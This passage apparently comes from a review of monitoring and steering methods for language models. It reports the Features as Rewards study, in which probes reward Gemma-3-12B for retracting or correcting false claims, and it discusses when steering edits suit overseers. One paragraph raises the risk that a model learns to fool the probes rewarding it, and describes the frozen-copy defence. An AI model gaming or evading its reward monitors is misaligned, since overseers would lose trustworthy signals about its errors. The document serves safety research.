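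Probes can also supply the reward for training a model to correct itself. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to find factual claims in long answers by Gemma-3-12B and flag those likely to be false. The model chose whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, then wrote a passage that did so. Other probes scored these passages, and training rewarded the high-scoring ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search provided the labels for the probes, so the method needs a way to check the claims used to train the probes, but not new ones.

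The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Of this, 10 points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 from its retractions and corrections. The other 35 points came from inserting those retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made it more careful in the rest of the text. The result also depended on extra computing, since the system wrote 32 candidate passages for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one.

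Correcting individual errors remained difficult. The monitor flagged 56% of false claims. The model corrected 22% of those and retracted 36%, so it corrected only about 12% of all false claims. About 15% of the flagged claims were accurate, and an overseer would want to know how often the model retracted them.

Computing the rewards for 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for having Gemini check every passage. Prasad and colleagues also used the probes to choose among 256 passages per false claim, and the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's.

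One reason for caution is that Gemini both supplied the labels and graded the results, so the evaluation could miss mistakes that Gemini made consistently. Another is that a model may learn to fool a probe that rewards it. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not change the activations they used. They found no sign that the trained model had learned to evade the probes, though it might with more training.

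### When editing is still worth choosing

Editing makes most sense when the overseer needs an answer immediately and can't generate several attempts. A person can't review every reply in a live conversation, and voting is hard to apply to long replies because no two are the same. A steering edit adds almost no computation to a reply. The overseer should first measure the edit's correction and disruption rates on past cases, since most of Liu's edits would have been worse than doing nothing.

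The overseer may also not be allowed to retrain the model, for example because several teams share it or a regulator has approved that exact version. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and the overseer can switch it off at once. Regulators may still want to test the steered model, because steering changes its behaviour.

Editing also suits people who need many small adjustments. Storing a direction for each behaviour takes much less space than storing a retrained model. Hsu and colleagues could also apply different adjustments within one reply. In their example, the reply contained an unchanged copy of a text, a more positive version and a more negative version. A fixed steering strength could only push the whole reply in one direction.

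If a prompt can describe the adjustment, the overseer should try prompting first. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) combines prompting and steering by training an edit to reproduce the changes a prompt makes to the activations, with a different strength at each token. In long conversations, some steering methods lose their effect or make the text less fluent, but the method of Xenos and colleagues held up over 20 turns and eventually matched a standing instruction in the prompt.
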